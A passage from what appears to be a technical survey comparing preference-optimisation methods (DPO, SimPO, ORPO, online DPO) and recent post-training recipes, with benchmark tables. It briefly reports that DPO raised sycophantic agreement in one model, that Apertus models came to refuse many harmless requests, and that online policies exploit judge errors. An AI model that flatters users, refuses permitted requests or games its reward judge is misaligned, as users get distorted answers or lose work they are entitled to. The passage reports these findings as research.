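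In another experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, followed by DPO-Positive at 53.6%, and SimPO came last at 38.2%. Because a few of so many comparisons could look significant by chance, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. At the resulting threshold of 0.0026, SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, and no other alternative differed significantly from it.

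From all these runs, Li estimates that model size accounts for about 50 points, the type of training about 10, sampling online instead of offline about 9, and the choice of loss about 1.

### How far the OXRL results can be trusted

The lack of a significant winner is weak evidence that the variants are equally good. Scores for the same method typically varied by about 2 points between runs. With five runs per method and such a strict threshold, a variant would have to be about 7 points better than DPO for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could therefore be real. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs also ended with the same training loss but different scores, so it isn't clear how independent the runs were.

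The 1-point estimate for the effect of the choice of loss seems to come from runs affected by a bug. Li found that the training code ignored the random seed when it ordered the data, which made repeated runs of most methods identical. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of one another before Li fixed the bug and within 3.2 points afterwards. The loss mattered much more in online training, where two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at early checkpoints, compared with 58.0% for SGRPO.

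Answer format also distorted the scores. The main results count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Li also reports scores with flexible matching, which accepts a correct number in other formats:

| Training | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
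| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The figures for 3 billion parameters predate the bug fix, so some differ slightly from those above. With flexible matching, all three methods lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 19 to 22 points. At 7 billion parameters, DPO was best and SimPO was less than a point ahead of SFT, so SimPO's rise to first place depends on the scoring rule. SFT came last among the trained 7-billion-parameter models under both rules, so its fall does not depend on the rule.

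The data may explain much of that fall. A small model can learn a lot from GSM8K's reference solutions, but a 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three quarters of the problems may write better solutions itself. The learning rate may have contributed too, because Li trained the largest models with LoRA but kept the learning rate used for full training. Li argues that LoRA didn't cause the reversal, since LoRA and full training scored similarly at 3 billion parameters, but the format problem also affected those scores. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the bug, so each of those results amounts to one run. SimPO's lead over DPO at that size was 26 problems out of 1,319.

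SimPO's poor results in the smaller models probably reflect its settings. Li describes the variants' settings as published defaults, but SimPO's β of 0.1 was far below the range its developers recommend. At that value, a gap of 0.5 between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token produces a reward difference of only 0.05. With γ at 0.5, the gradient weight is 0.61 if the chosen answer leads by that much and 0.63 if the rejected one does. Training therefore gives about the same weight to every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly.

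All the models had also been instruction-tuned before the study, and the training task was mathematics with exact answers. The results are therefore more relevant to specialising a finished model than to the first preference stage of a chat assistant.

### Varying the loss, the data and the sampling

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared losses on chat and summarisation, tuning each one separately. They divide losses into pairwise ones, which depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, and pointwise ones, which raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. Llama models with 8 billion parameters scored 19.0 to 21.5 on Arena-Hard when trained with these four losses, and 13.5 to 17.3 when trained with four pointwise losses.

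They suggest that a pointwise loss can also change when the scores of all answers to a prompt rise or fall together, and that fitting these shifts uses some of the model's capacity without improving the order of the answers. Such shifts don't affect a pairwise loss because they cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from another's.

The choice of loss made little difference on an easier task. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. With seven of the eight losses, the model won 90% to 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and with the eighth it won 87%. The SFT model won 36%, so adding a preference stage raised the win rate by over 50 points, far more than changing the loss did.

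ORPO was designed to combine SFT and preference training in one stage, but it worked better as a separate stage after SFT. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its length-controlled win rate was 14.8% in the original one-stage form and 24.1% when it followed SFT and dropped its own SFT term. DPO scored 23.4%. Using 10% of UltraChat for SFT, or about 21,000 conversations, was enough to reach at least 95% of the results with the full dataset.

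Neither study found a pairwise alternative that clearly beats DPO. They disagree about SimPO, which did about as well as DPO once Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it. This supports the view that SimPO did worse in Li's study because of the settings used there.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. Ivison and colleagues found that the data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) changes only the data used for DPO. It reports that UltraMix, a mixture selected by scoring the answers in existing datasets, outperformed larger individual datasets.

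For sampling, the most detailed recent comparison comes from Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on open models from a group of Swiss research institutions. They trained an intermediate version of their 8-billion-parameter model in four ways. The development benchmarks are those they used to make decisions, and the held-out benchmarks are those they did not use:

| Training | Development | Held-out |
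|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs mixed | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 0.6 and 1.2 points, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found a gap of over 20 points on AlpacaEval 2. The value of online sampling therefore depends heavily on what the benchmark measures. With the final SFT versions of the model, online training alone matched the mixture, and Xu and colleagues chose it because it was simpler.

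Changing the loss mattered about as much as changing the sampling. In earlier tests on Apertus 1.0, the best of 60 standard DPO runs gained 4.1 points over SFT, while length-normalised DPO gained 5.5 points with fewer settings tried.

Similar average scores can also hide large trade-offs between benchmarks. The ten best standard DPO runs had averages within 0.5 points of one another, but their AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 31% to 44%. Their scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic content, ranged from 57% to 74%, all below the SFT model's 78.5%.

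### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how published recipes changed. Llama 3, released in July 2024, went through six rounds in which developers trained a reward model, used it to select sampled answers, fine-tuned on the best ones and then ran DPO. Tülu 3 followed in November 2024 with a simpler sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. A pool of models generated the answers for its preference pairs, and a language model judged them. In Geng and colleagues' tests, DPO on these pairs raised the SFT model's average score by about 6 points.

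Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the same three stages but used a different source of preference pairs for its reasoning models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that few open reasoning models were available to form a varied pool. They instead used delta learning, taking the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. This produced 200,000 pairs, one per prompt, without a judge.

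They also report a direct reason for using comparisons. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers made their model worse, but DPO with answers from the same model as the chosen side made it better. These are the results at each stage for the 32-billion-parameter Think model:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
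| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in coding, while RLVR did more for logic puzzles and following instructions. DPO lowered the IFEval score by 3.3 points. This drop is probably real, because repeated tests of one model typically differ by about 0.9 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell too. DPO also improved chat, but after longer RLVR the AlpacaEval win rate was back to its level before DPO.

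DPO may still have helped the later stage, since Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning brought greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. The different roles of the two stages also fit the account by Zhao and colleagues, who expect preference optimisation to leave some failures unresolved because they appear only when the model acts on its own earlier steps.

The Instruct models, which answer directly, learned mainly from two sets of 125,000 pairs. One set came from the same two Qwen models, and the other used GPT as a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone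 led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the Qwen pairs alone. A model trained on pairs with a large gap in quality can therefore learn something other than quality.

Ettinger and colleagues trained for one pass and tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs, because stopping early was important. Another group trained the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on the same preference data for one pass, with batches of 32, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a β of 5 (*WildTrace*, 2026). Such a large β suggests that the loss averages over tokens. If so, for a 200-token answer it would be equivalent to a β of 5/200, or 0.025, in ordinary DPO.

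SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, was also trained on pairs built from models of different ability, but without reinforcement learning. Its developers merged several checkpoints by averaging their parameters, which combines the strengths of different points in training without further training. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a similar recipe. After SFT, its developers used anchored preference optimisation (APO), a relative of DPO, and then merged checkpoints. They trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens during SFT and 16,000 during the preference stage. In the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, one version of APO was among the pointwise losses that did worse than DPO on chat at 8 billion parameters.

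### Apertus 1.5

The Apertus models, released in 2026 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, run DPO after reinforcement learning, the reverse of Olmo 3's order. Xu and colleagues took their prompts from Olmo 3's preference data but discarded the answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model's offline stage, 24 models with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters answered every prompt. A large Qwen model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

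This gave 245,898 pairs with an average gap of 3.8 points, close to the maximum of 4. The judge was one of the 24 models and generated 22% of the chosen answers, so its scores may be biased towards its own answers. The offline loss averaged over tokens, with a β of 25 and a learning rate of 1e-6. For a 250-token answer, that β equals 0.1 in ordinary DPO.

Both models then went through online DPO with a β of 0.1 and a smaller Qwen model as judge. The 8-billion-parameter model generated 12 answers to each of about 243,000 prompts, or 2.9 million answers. The larger model generated eight per prompt. Both runs took less than 12 hours, but the larger model's run used 144 machines, while the smaller model's used 24.

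These are the average scores after each stage:

| Model and benchmarks | SFT | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, development | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| 8B, held-out | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| 70B, development | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| 70B, held-out | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

On the development benchmarks, DPO gained more than reinforcement learning at both sizes. The gains were smaller on the held-out benchmarks, especially for the larger model, which gained 5.9 points on the development benchmarks but only 0.7 on the held-out ones. Some of the difference may come from choosing settings that suited the development benchmarks. The held-out set also has only six tests, and none of them measures chat, where the gains were largest. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 25.9% to 59.4%.

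Although some scores improved, the larger model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 75.2 to 66.7. Both models also refused many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

The two models needed different recipes because online DPO alone made the larger model's answers short and brittle. Reinforcement learning had already cut its average chat answer from 367 to 253 tokens, and offline DPO lengthened it to 495. The online settings that worked best at 8 billion parameters also failed when tested on Apertus 1.0's 70-billion-parameter model, where they shortened answers from 280 tokens to 160. Settings tuned on a small model may not transfer to a large one, even within the same family.

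After DPO, Xu and colleagues gave the smaller model a short final training stage that used written feedback on how well its answers followed the project's published principles. The model's held-out average fell from 52.6 to 51.7.

### Recipes that drop a stage

*Thomson* (2026) describes a recipe that drops the separate SFT stage and keeps preference training. Its developers found that SFT could quickly damage a model's general abilities, even with broad training data, while DPO caused much less forgetting. They therefore run DPO twice, first on a broad mixture and then on multi-step research tasks, and add an SFT term during DPO where the model needs to learn a format from examples.

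*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe from Amazon that uses no DPO. The recipe starts with SFT on 9 million examples, continues with six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF. The team puts stages with easily exploited rewards towards the end to limit how long training is exposed to them. RLHF comes last because preference rewards for open-ended answers carry the greatest risk.

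That last stage raised Arena-Hard scores from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. Chang and colleagues also measured three search benchmarks before and after it. Scores on two hardly changed, and the third fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Their recipe therefore still includes a preference stage that clearly improves open-ended answers, but this stage uses a reward model and fresh samples instead of fixed pairs.

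Reinforcement learning became central to many recipes after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Lambert and Timbers list Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 among the 2026 models that go from SFT to reinforcement learning, and neither outline includes a DPO stage. GLM-5 learns reasoning first, then multi-step tasks, then general behaviour.

Other laboratories have adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which MiMo Flash v2 introduced in January 2026. Developers first train several specialist models, each with SFT and reinforcement learning in one domain. A general model, the student, then generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist at each token. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists.

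RLHF amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\* is the best policy. On-policy distillation minimises a closely related objective, KL(π ‖ π_teacher), with the teacher in place of π\*. Unlike a preference pair, the teacher also provides the student with a target for every token.

Lambert and Timbers give several reasons for the change. Training on mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some abilities while weakening others. Separate teams can train specialists in parallel, and researchers have learned how to make on-policy distillation work well. These reasons concern the drawbacks and organisation of reinforcement learning and don't show that DPO stopped helping. A specialist's own training may also include preference data.

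### DPO, SimPO and online DPO in practice

The table summarises the practical differences. Its settings are starting points, since the best values depend on the model, the data and whether the loss averages over tokens.

| | DPO | SimPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Fixed preference pairs | Fixed preference pairs | Prompts and a judge or answer checker |
| Models in memory | Policy and reference, or only the policy if developers compute the reference's log-probabilities in advance | Policy only | Policy, reference and usually a judge, plus a copy of the policy for sampling |
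| Sampling cost | None with existing pairs | None with existing pairs | High: two or more new answers per prompt, often 8 to 12 |
| Main settings | β near 0.1, or about 5 to 25 with averaging over tokens; learning rate of 5e-7 to 1e-6; one pass | β of 2 to 10; γ/β of about 0.1 to 0.8; learning rate of 1e-6 or lower; one pass | β near 0.1; learning rate; answers per prompt; how often to refresh the answers |
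| Typical failure | Chosen answers become less likely, and answers grow longer | Over-optimisation and loss of other abilities, especially at high learning rates | The policy exploits the judge's errors |
| Best-supported use | A cheap stage after SFT, using pairs with a clear difference in quality | Improving chat when memory is limited and developers can tune the settings and test other abilities | Getting more from preference training when a reliable judge and enough computing power are available |
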